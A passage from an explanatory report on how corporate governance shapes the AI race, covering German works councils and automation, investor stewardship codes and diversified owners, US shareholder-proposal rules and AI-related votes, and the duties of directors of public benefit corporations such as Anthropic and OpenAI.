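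Workplaces with councils bought better robots rather than more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of their staff in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher than at workplaces without councils, and about 15 points higher while they were installing the robots.

Better management, rather than the councils, may explain part of this. Employees have to choose to form a council, and large workplaces are much more likely to have one. Comparing each group with similar workplaces that had no robots removes lasting differences between them, but well-run factories may also be better at introducing robots.

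Weaker evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives made more use of advanced technology. An earlier version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), also found more training at these workplaces and no evidence of job losses. These are correlations at one point in time, so the explanation may be that modern workplaces are more likely to have representatives.

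### Why a seat changes how a firm automates

Worker representatives answer to people who already work at the company and want it to survive. If an insurer refuses to use AI while its rivals cut their prices, it may lose the jobs its representatives want to protect. The representatives therefore have good reason to accept the technology and bargain over who gets retrained, whether jobs disappear through retirement or dismissal, and whether the software monitors staff. German law also gives them more power over dismissals than over the choice of machines.

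This bargaining can change which technology a company buys. Suppose a cheap claims tool saves an insurer $5,000 a year for each job it replaces, and a better one saves $25,000. If a works council insists on retraining and slower dismissals, costing the equivalent of $10,000 a year per job, the cheap tool would lose money but the better one would still save $15,000. Findeisen and colleagues give this as a reason robots raised productivity more at workplaces with councils. Economists call tools like the cheap one "so-so" automation because they displace workers but add little to productivity.

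The same incentives limit what worker representatives can do about the race. A works council does not represent the young people an insurer would have hired, or the shops where its claims handlers spend their wages. If an insurer automates 63% of its tasks over ten years by not replacing people who leave, its council might approve every step. The other four insurers would eventually lose about as many sales as if it had dismissed the same number of people at once. A worker director who wants the insurer to prosper has no more reason than a shareholder to consider those losses.

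### From robots and buyouts to AI agents

The studies of owners and managers describe how companies behaved before ChatGPT, and none of them measured the use of modern AI. Comparing current adoption rates by type of owner would mean little unless the companies were in the same industry, because adoption varies widely between industries. According to IT Brief New Zealand, 76% of technology, media and telecommunications companies with private equity owners use AI, but only 39% of those in retail and consumer goods do.

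A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, found that companies under scrutiny over labour issues invested in AI automation rather than in other information technology. If that holds generally, criticising a company's treatment of its workers could speed up their replacement, unless the workers also have some formal power over how the company responds.

For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 440 German companies with works councils in 2025. Of those that used AI and saw productivity gains, 40% had used some of the gains to cut staff, 82% had used the time saved to improve products and eliminate errors, and 70% had reduced overtime. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 in the 2024 survey to 31 in 2025. Because the survey included only companies with councils, it cannot show whether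 the councils prevented any job cuts. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project to study how German works councils affect AI adoption, a subject it calls "largely unstudied".

The finding that powerful owners take a larger share for themselves probably applies to AI too, since it does not depend on any particular technology. The finding that they push companies that have fallen behind probably also applies. AI improves so quickly that a company can fall behind within a year, which gives activists many more targets than they had with factory computers.

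The studies that found no increase in investment or robots are a poorer guide to AI adoption. Companies record robots as assets, but they usually pay for AI agents by subscription or by use. An insurer could automate half its claims work without buying any equipment, and a researcher looking only at its investment would miss the change.

Works councils may also find AI agents harder to deal with than robots. A factory orders a robot months before it arrives, which leaves time to negotiate and train people, whereas an insurer can switch on an AI agent in software it already uses. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that some managements do not regularly involve their councils, and that disputes then arise over how long AI trials should last and how the company handles data. Retraining also protects workers less reliably, because a welder displaced by a robot could learn to program or maintain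 it, but AI agents can already do much of the office work that a displaced claims handler might train for.

Labour shortages give employees some protection, but AI could weaken it. Findeisen and colleagues found that councils affected whether workers kept their jobs only where replacements were easy to find. Where hiring was difficult, companies that installed robots kept their workers with or without a council. If an AI agent can do the whole job, a company would not need to find a replacement, and more employees would have to rely on whatever formal rights they have.

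## Stewardship codes and investors who own the whole market

Many of the investors who push companies to cut costs also own those companies' competitors. A pension fund that tracks the stock market might hold all five insurers in the earlier example, the shops where their claims handlers spend their wages, and the companies that sell the insurers AI. Such a fund is a diversified owner, meaning it holds so much of the market that its returns fall when one company harms others. In theory it should want less racing, but investors have asked AI companies for reports and board committees rather than for delay.

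### How a stewardship code works

Stewardship is investors' use of votes, dialogue and other rights to influence the companies they own. A stewardship code sets out principles for doing this well. Britain introduced one in 2010 and Japan in 2014. The codes are for fund managers, pension funds and their advisers, not for the companies that investors own.

Signing the British code is voluntary, but fund managers value signatory status because it helps them win clients. By February 2025 the code had 297 signatories representing £52.3 trillion of assets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FRC publishes revised UK Stewardship Code 2026*. The current version, the Financial Reporting Council's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), requires signatories to "apply and explain", which means they must apply every principle that fits their business and explain each year how they did it. Japan's code uses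 "comply or explain", which lets investors skip a principle if they give a good enough reason.

Suppose a British fund manager fears that rapid automation at the insurers it invests in will weaken demand across its portfolio. Under the UK Stewardship Code, it describes its policies, staff and conflicts of interest in a background document, which it must resubmit at least every four years. In its annual report, it identifies the risk and describes its meetings with the insurers and their results, including any setbacks. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the code, reviews the report before accepting the manager as a signatory.

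The regulator judges the quality of the reporting, not whether any insurer slowed down, so a manager who urged the same insurers to automate faster could write an equally good report.

### What Britain took out of its definition

The 2020 code defined good stewardship as earning investors' clients a long-term return, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The new code drops the quoted phrase, which Manifest calls one of the most controversial changes. The Financial Reporting Council's *Feedback statement* (2025) explains that some people had read the phrase as setting separate goals that every signatory had to prove it had achieved.

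The 2026 definition ends at "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". The supporting text says investors take account of long-term risks while "having regard to the economy, the environment and society", wording drawn from British directors' duty under section 172. Linklaters reads the change as leaving shareholders to decide what sustainable value means for their own investments.

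The new wording weakens the moral case for restraint more than the financial one. It gives less support to an investor who wants to protect strangers from dangerous AI at its clients' expense. But signatories must still identify and respond to "market-wide and systemic risks", which the code describes as those that investors cannot reduce by diversifying. An AI accident that damaged the whole economy would qualify, and so would a collapse in consumer spending.

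Japan's code has a narrower purpose. The draft of its latest revision, the Financial Services Agency's *Principles for Responsible Institutional Investors* (2025), defines investors' responsibilities in terms of medium- to long-term returns. Japanese reformers have mainly wanted sluggish companies to become more valuable, so an investor following the code might well press an insurer to automate sooner.

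The final version, which the agency describes in *Revision of the Stewardship Code* (2025), encourages investors to approach companies together and to be more open about which shares they hold. Joint approaches could help diversified owners, since a company would find it harder to ignore five funds that each hold 2% of its shares than to ignore one. During the consultation, some respondents warned investors not to use their combined holdings aggressively or for short-term profit.

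### Why an owner of everything might want less racing

The diversified-owner argument has four premises:

1. The investor owns a slice of nearly every listed company, including rivals in the same industry.
2. Some of the harm that one company does falls on other companies in the portfolio.
3. That harm is sometimes larger than the company's own gain.
4. The investor can persuade or force the company to hold back, at a cost smaller than the harm avoided.

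If all four are true, the investor should press for restraint out of self-interest. Suppose an early launch would add $10 billion to a developer's value but raise the chance of an accident that cuts the value of a $60 trillion stock market by 20%. If that chance rises by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss to the market is $12 billion. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain $500 million from the launch and lose an expected $600 million. Someone who owned only the developer, worth $1 trillion, would gain $10 billion and lose an expected $200 million, and so would want to launch. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence.

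The automation race is a clearer example. A single owner of all five insurers in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model would choose an automation rate of 35%, which is best for the five together, rather than the 63% that competition produces. Ordinary diversified owners might move the insurers part of the way toward 35%. Under the same equations, the rate would be 49% if managers cared half as much about each rival's profit as about their own, and 56% if they cared a quarter as much.

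Three frontier developers under one owner would have even more reason to slow down, because the owner would take the whole danger into account and would not care which developer won the prize. In Gan's model, this is the common rule that cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

### Who pays for the persuasion

The fourth premise is the weakest, partly because the voters are usually fund managers investing other people's money. Suppose an index fund has $1 billion in one company and charges 0.05% a year. If the manager's efforts raise that company's value by 1%, the clients gain $10 million and the manager gains $5,000 a year in fees. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that index fund managers therefore spend too little on stewardship and defer too much to executives.

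The financial incentive to act looks stronger when a danger threatens the entire market. A manager with $10 trillion in such funds would earn an extra $5 million a year if everything it held rose by 0.1%. But competing managers would benefit from the same rise without spending anything, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others, which is a version of the problem the investors were trying to solve.

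Clients also want different things. The same manager may run a whole-market fund for a pension scheme and a technology fund for savers betting on the AI race. It owes a duty to each group, and pressing a developer to delay deployment might help one and hurt the other.

Even a determined investor has to persuade directors. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* confirmed that directors of Delaware companies may not sacrifice their own company's value to benefit shareholders' other holdings, so the investor has to show that the request would also benefit the company. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes would defeat the investor's proposal anyway.

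### Owners who gain from the boom, and harm they never see

A diversified owner also shares in the profits from AI. If the early launch in the example made other companies' software cheaper and added $3 billion to their combined value, the fund would make a net gain and should want the launch to go ahead. By late 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. Most of them were spending heavily on AI or supplying companies that were, so an investor in that index has a large financial stake in the race continuing.

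An investor who also owns the insurers' AI supplier prefers more automation. The insurers pay 30% of the wage that the AI replaces. If half of that fee is the supplier's profit, each automated task is worth 85% of the wage to the investor before subtracting lost sales, instead of 70%, and the investor's preferred automation rate rises from 35% to 50%.

Displaced workers also lose wages, but an owner of all five insurers counts that loss only where it reduces sales. A fund holding every listed share would not have recorded Hugging Face's losses from OpenAI's break-in, because Hugging Face is not a listed company.

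Deaths are even harder to capture in a portfolio's value. A $60 trillion stock market is worth about $7,300 for each person alive, so an investor who cared only about the portfolio would value the loss of everyone on Earth at about that much per person. American regulators routinely value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. A diversified owner has more reason for caution than an owner of one developer, but far less than the public.

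### Airline tickets and coal

Economists have argued for a decade over whether shared owners soften competition. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) studied American air routes where the same fund managers were large shareholders of competing airlines. They estimated that ticket prices were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate owners. One of their tests used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another big fund manager, which increased the overlap in ownership for reasons unrelated to airlines.

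Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reanalysed the airline data and found no effect of common ownership on ticket prices. The original measure combines ownership with each airline's market share, and market shares change along with prices for many other reasons. They concluded that market shares, not ownership, produced the earlier result.

Critics also ask how a fund manager's wishes would reach the person who sets fares. Miguel Antón and colleagues (2023) found that companies with more shared owners tie their executives' pay less closely to performance, which could make those executives compete less hard even without instructions from the fund manager.

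If that is right, diversified ownership might already be slowing AI deployment a little without anybody asking for it. Any effect on the release race cannot be large, because Microsoft and Alphabet are both racing even though they share many of their biggest outside shareholders.

The airline research points to a problem with asking investors to slow AI down. Investors who can discourage rivals from racing can also discourage them from cutting prices, and courts may not distinguish between the two. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal producers to reduce output and raise prices. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. A manager who asked several AI developers to slow down together would risk a similar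 lawsuit, even if it had good reasons.

### American rules on dialogue and votes

The United States has no official stewardship code. A group of large investors wrote a voluntary framework in 2017, but no regulator checks whether they follow it. Investors' influence depends instead on the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has been making that influence harder to exercise.

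The first change made it harder for large investors to pressure companies in private. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if it is passive, but must file a longer one if it tries to influence control. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that investors could lose the short form by pressuring management, for instance by making their votes for directors depend on a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard, which hold more than 5% of many companies, briefly stopped meeting with those companies. Investors could still explain their views, but they could lose the short form if they threatened to vote against directors unless the company delayed a model.

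The second set of changes concerns shareholder proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that under Rule 14a-8, a listed company must put qualifying shareholders' proposals on the ballot it sends out before its annual meeting. Most proposals are only advisory. A company that wanted to leave one out used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they would not object.

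In November 2025 the staff stopped judging nearly all of these requests. For the 2026 season, a company only had to state that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal. The following month, an executive order directed the SEC to consider revising or rescinding its proposal rules, with a particular focus on social and environmental topics (Holland & Knight, 2026). In August 2026 the staff stopped responding altogether, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

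In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals from its ballot, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is one of the two main proxy advisers, firms that advise investors how to vote. Across all American companies, the number of environmental and social proposals filed by midyear fell from 605 in 2024 to 275 in 2026, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* by Mishra (2026) of ISS, the other main adviser.

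On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should govern instead. According to an SEC announcement (2026), a separate proposal would end the public notices in which shareholders argue for their proposals.

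Comments on abolishing the shareholder proposal rule closed on November 20, and a final vote could come before the 2027 proxy season, according to talking points by McRitchie (2026, *Lobby Day*), the shareholder who sued Meta's directors. He objects that the SEC estimated the savings, about $39.6 million a year, but not the rule's benefits. If the rule is abolished, companies could still choose to accept proposals. Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

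### What shareholders have asked AI companies for

Shareholders began submitting proposals about AI to the big technology companies soon after ChatGPT was released. In December 2023, a proposal for a report on AI misinformation won 21% of the vote at Microsoft, with support from Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The table lists some of the main votes since then. Where special shares distort the result, it also gives the result recalculated without insiders' votes.

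| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Official vote | Without insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI, prompted by risks to workers | 37.5% | No special shares |
| Meta, May 2024 | A yearly report on misinformation from generative AI | 16.7% | 53.6% or 56.3% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on how well it detects customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Over 26% | No special shares |
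| Amazon, May 2026 | A report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% | No special shares |
| Meta, May 2026 | A report on risks from the data used to train AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on risks from the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

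Both 2024 figures for Meta come from Open MIC, which co-filed the proposal. The lower appears in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* and the higher in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). By Open MIC's count, a similar proposal at Alphabet that year won 45.7% of independent votes.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) shows how to estimate the outside vote. The training-data proposal received 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast. If all 8.36 billion votes attached to the special shares went against it, outside shareholders cast the other 4.01 billion, and 37.6% of those were in favour. This is the maximum, because the figure would be lower if any special shares supported the proposal or were not voted. The Meta estimate for 2026 assumes that all of Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes went against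 the proposal and that everyone else voted. If turnout was lower, the estimate would be higher.

None of these proposals asked a company to release a model later or automate more slowly. The climate proposals come closest, because building fewer data centres is one way to meet an emissions target. But Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, whose fund led the filing at Alphabet, said shareholders wanted a strategy that "preserves both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy", according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). On automation, Walmart's shareholders voted in 2026 on a proposal about AI's effects on the company's workforce.

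The rule discourages bolder requests because it lets companies exclude shareholder proposals that deal with ordinary business or try to micromanage. A proposal to wait six months before launching probably does both. A request for a report is much more likely to reach the ballot.

Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The drop from 2025 to 2026 is little evidence of a change in investors' views, because proposals resubmitted in 2026 received about as much support as before. Support for the training-data proposal rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and barely changed at Alphabet, while support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Newer, less popular proposals pulled the average down. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is harder to dismiss. Mishra suggests that some investors have retreated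 from social and environmental proposals generally, either because they reconsidered or because they feared a political backlash.

Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from returning to the ballot. Under the current rule, a company may exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it won less than 15% of the vote the last time. Alphabet could therefore probably exclude the training-data proposal in 2027, even though more than a third of outside votes may have supported it.

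Proposals sometimes have an effect without passing. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the request for formal AI oversight. SHARE (2026), which filed that request jointly with two investment firms, complained that the board had in fact removed clear responsibility for AI. It is hard to know whether investors' interest prompted the committee or Alphabet wanted one anyway.

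On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on whether customers such as armed forces are misusing the company's technology. The shareholders who filed the proposal hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions, so the result depends on the large fund managers.

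### What large investors say they expect

Some of those managers have published expectations about AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, said in 2023 that it wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to explain how they use it, and company managers to assess its risks. It also supports regulation. Legal & General, a large British asset manager, similarly asks for board oversight, risk management and transparency. Neither asks companies in general to deploy AI more slowly, though a serious risk assessment might sometimes lead a company to delay a launch.

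Many investors follow the proxy advisers' recommendations. ISS recommended voting for the Meta misinformation proposal in 2024. Since 2025, Glass Lewis's standard policy has allowed it to recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused shareholders material harm. This gives directors a personal reason to pay attention to AI oversight, but the policy applies only after harm has occurred and shareholders have suffered from it. Glass Lewis also plans to stop offering a single standard set of recommendations in 2027, so its influence may shrink.

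### Whether codes change companies

There is little good evidence that a stewardship code by itself changes what companies do. In 2018 a British government review led by John Kingman called the code "not effective in practice" because it produced statements of policy rather than results. The 2020 version therefore required signatories to report outcomes, but investors are reporting their own successes, and a company may already have been planning the change. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that complying with its code in form is not enough. Researchers also struggle to isolate a code's effect because it is introduced to all of a country's investors at once, often around the same time as other reforms. Japan, for example, introduced a governance code for companies a year after its stewardship code.

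Individual efforts by investors have clearer results. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li (2015) examined 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to improve American companies' environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded 18% of the time. Share prices rose about 7% more than expected in the year after successful attempts began, and moved about as expected after unsuccessful ones. The manager presumably chose companies where it thought it could succeed, and mostly asked for things that were good for the company itself.

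The closest test of the diversified-owner argument concerns carbon emissions, which also harm the rest of a portfolio. José Azar and colleagues (2021) found that the three big index managers focused their private discussions on large emitters, and that companies in which they held more shares later cut emissions more. This is a correlation, and the managers may have been asking for cuts that regulators and customers already wanted, whereas an AI developer's customers mostly want the next model sooner.

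Those three managers had their most visible success in changing who sits on boards. In 2017 they began voting against directors at companies with few or no female directors. Todd Gormley and colleagues (2023) estimated that the campaigns led American companies to add at least two and a half times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016. The change cost companies little, and the managers could check for it in a public list of directors and punish directors who refused. Delaying a frontier model would cost a company far more, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has delayed one.

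## What a benefit-corporation charter changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use the form. People who buy shares in such a company accept in advance that its directors may give up some profit for a public purpose. Investors who want an ordinary company to delay deployment have to persuade its directors that the company itself will gain, but a benefit corporation's directors don't need that justification. The form gives directors much more legal freedom to be cautious, but they remain almost as free to deploy quickly, and very few people can challenge either decision in court.

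### What the statute asks of directors

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation is still an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, so shareholders elect the directors and receive the profits. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *From Algorithms to Altruism* by the law firm Farrell Fritz.

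The directors must balance three things:

- shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the charter

The benefit-corporation statute does not rank the interests that directors must balance or say how much weight each should get. It also says that directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. If criminals used a developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital might be able to sue the company for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for balancing those interests badly.

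Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can bring that claim. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. Going public therefore makes a large developer much easier to sue. At an unlisted developer worth $500 billion, the shareholders would need $10 billion of stock. At Anthropic, now worth more than $1 trillion, they need about 0.0002% of the company. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so many of them could probably meet the threshold alone. A worried safety researcher who holds enough stock might therefore be able to sue.

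Winning a lawsuit over how directors balanced the required interests would be much harder. The statute treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Charters usually include a clause shielding directors from damages, and under that clause even a complete failure to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

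At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it. A developer could aim to publish more safety research, report that it did so, and omit from the statement a model it launched too early.

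A company's charter can set stricter terms. It can require public reports and outside certification, and it can treat a failure to balance competing interests as a breach of the duty of loyalty. It could also name a narrower benefit, such as protecting the public by finishing outside tests before each release. Such terms would come much closer to an obligation, and founders who expect a race could adopt them before they have shareholders who could object.

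### Joining, leaving and two similar labels

An existing company becomes a public benefit corporation by amending its charter, as Open Casebook explains. This normally takes the approval of the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes, and the company can give up that status the same way. Delaware's 2013 law required the approval of 90% of the shares to become a benefit corporation and two thirds to stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly also gave shareholders who opposed becoming one appraisal rights, which let them demand a court-set price for their shares. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained special voting rules, but the state abolished them in 2020.

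The change made benefit-corporation status more attractive to companies that wanted to try it, but also less binding. A founder with a majority of the votes and a supportive board can now end that status quickly unless the charter requires a larger majority.

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company, though people often mistake it for a kind of charity or confuse the legal form with B Corp certification, which is a private label.

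| | Public benefit corporation | Certified B Corp | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | A legal form | A label from B Lab, a nonprofit | A legal form |
| Can owners take profits? | Yes | Yes | It has no owners, and cannot distribute profits |
| Who checks its conduct? | Shareholders | B Lab | Mainly state attorneys general and the tax authority |
| How it can end | A charter amendment | B Lab withdraws it or the company lets it lapse | The nonprofit can close, but its assets must normally stay in charitable use |

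A company can have both the certification and the legal form, as the clothing company Patagonia does. B Lab examines how a company treats its workers and the environment, whereas Delaware law only requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of others. But B Lab's only sanction is to withdraw its certification. It required Etsy, an online marketplace, to become a benefit corporation to stay certified, and Etsy let its certification lapse in 2017 instead. Earlier that year, an activist investor had demanded lower costs, and the board had replaced the chief executive.

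Latsonas (2026) argues in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's attorney general could in principle also sue a benefit corporation that betrayed its purpose. The benefit-corporation statute itself gives the attorney general no such role.

### The first court ruling

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of benefit-corporation directors on July 29, 2026. The case concerned MPower, a benefit corporation that lends to international students and was about to fall below the cash balance its lenders required. Two of those lenders offered rescue financing that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. They would convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Shareholders with more than half the stock asked for a vote but did not get one. A committee of independent directors approved the deal.

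Holders of nearly 30% of the shares sued, and Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). He held that the *Revlon* duty to get shareholders the best price in a sale of control does not bind a benefit corporation's directors, because it conflicts with their duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary decisions. The statutory protection was enough here because the shareholders admitted that the committee was disinterested and complained only that it had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

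The shareholders also argued that the committee had not done any balancing, but they raised this too late. Cook replied that they could have requested the company's records to find out whether it had. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, say the protection is in effect a "statutory business judgment rule" and advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests.

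The ruling helps a developer's board that wants to sell to a more careful buyer. In the earlier example, a benefit corporation's directors could probably accept the more careful bidder's $45 billion over the rival bid of $50 billion. But the MPower case also shows how the protection works when nobody defends the public benefit. Shareholders lost most of their ownership, and the court never had to consider whether the deal was good for students.

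### Two boards with the same charter

Suppose two developers have Anthropic's stated purpose, and each has finished a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Both boards expect a six-month delay to cost shareholders $2 billion and save them $1 billion by reducing the risk of a disaster. Each board reads its safety team's report and discusses all three interests.

The cautious board delays its launch and records in its minutes that shareholders will lose money, but that the danger to hospitals, banks and everyone else justifies the loss. The hurried board launches on schedule because, according to its minutes, a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead and the revenue will pay for safety research. A hedge fund sues the cautious board, and an employee with $2 million of shares sues the hurried one.

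Both suits would probably fail. Each board was informed, and no director had a conflict of interest, since owning shares in the company does not count as one. A sensible person could have approved either decision. People in the industry sincerely make the hurried board's argument. NPR reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that building too fast is reckless, but that not building could leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A judge would have no good way to decide which concern should weigh more for a particular model.

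Comparing the same two boards at an ordinary company shows what the charter adds.

| Decision | Ordinary Delaware company | Public benefit corporation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay for humanity's sake, at shareholders' expense | Probably a breach of duty | Probably protected |
| Launch on time to stay ahead | Protected | Probably protected |

The charter therefore matters only to the cautious board, which gains permission to wait. It gives neither board much motive to do so. The same kind of investors elect both boards, the directors still hold shares, and rivals will take the cautious company's customers just as quickly. A close race even makes it easier to use the charter to justify deploying sooner, because the more dangerous the rival seems, the stronger the public-interest case for beating it.

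Cook's reasoning suggests that the charter does give directors one modest obligation, to inform themselves about the people their decision affects as well as about shareholders' returns. If the hurried board had studied only revenue forecasts and never asked what the model could do to a hospital, the employee would have a much stronger case. But damages would still be unlikely, and a court order to stop the launch would help only if the employee learned of the board's failure in time.

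An insurer's board would be in a similar position. If the charter named secure employment as its public benefit, the directors could keep a thousand claims handlers at shareholders' expense. They could also dismiss them, arguing that an insurer with higher costs than its rivals would eventually go out of business and all its employees would lose their jobs.

### What could have changed at Twitter

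Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 raised a conflict between price and public interest. Musk offered $44 billion, well above the company's market value. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis imagines directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square. He says the price was so high that refusing to sell would have breached their duties, and a benefit charter is meant to avoid this problem.

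Gadinis somewhat overstates the old duty, since an ordinary Delaware board may refuse to sell the company at all. Twitter's directors briefly resisted Musk's bid with a poison pill. But once they agreed to sell for cash, they could not have chosen a lower bid from someone they trusted more. When Musk tried to back out a few months later, they sued to make him complete the purchase. Under a benefit charter, they could have let him leave if they had thought his ownership would harm users more than the money would help shareholders.

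The charter would have removed a legal obstacle to refusing the offer, but the board might well have sold to him anyway. Shareholders voted overwhelmingly for the deal, and a board that rejected it would have had to face them at the next election.

### How xAI and OpenAI used the form

xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 in order to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's, and The Decoder says they required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. The status did not noticeably slow xAI, which began releasing its Grok chatbot that November, less than a year after its founding.

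xAI dropped the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports. Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own public mission. xAI made no announcement, and outsiders could easily miss the change. Later that year, after xAI had raised $5 billion, Farrell Fritz published its analysis of the company's benefit-corporation strategy and wondered whether investors had overlooked the risks. By then the strategy no longer existed. A label that a company can drop without its investors or their lawyers noticing is a poor signal of its intentions.

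OpenAI started as a nonprofit and came to the benefit-corporation form later. A nonprofit cannot distribute profits to owners, a rule that Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, calls the "nondistribution constraint". From 2019 OpenAI worked around this rule by running a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested on the understanding that this company had no duty to make money for Microsoft. Jones writes that OpenAI eventually found even this arrangement too restrictive to raise the capital it wanted.

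In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Most companies that become benefit corporations reduce their directors' obligation to serve shareholders, but OpenAI increased it, because directors who had been free to put the mission first now had to balance it against investors' returns. Under the attorneys general's terms, directors must still put the mission first on safety and security, an exception that other benefit corporations would not have.

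### Whether benefit corporations behave differently

Nearly two dozen Delaware benefit corporations trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Anthropic is by far the largest. Ortutay's other examples are the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and Veeva, a software company that went public in 2013 and converted to a benefit corporation in 2021.

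Lemonade is the closest real company to the insurers in the automation race. Its stated purpose concerns charitable giving, and it donates part of its unused premiums to charities that customers choose. Its main selling point is automation, and it advertises that its software can settle some claims in seconds with no human involved. A board can therefore take the public benefit named in its charter seriously and still automate as fast as possible. Veeva's charter is more promising for workers because it lists high-quality employment among its aims, although Veeva adopted it before the current AI race.

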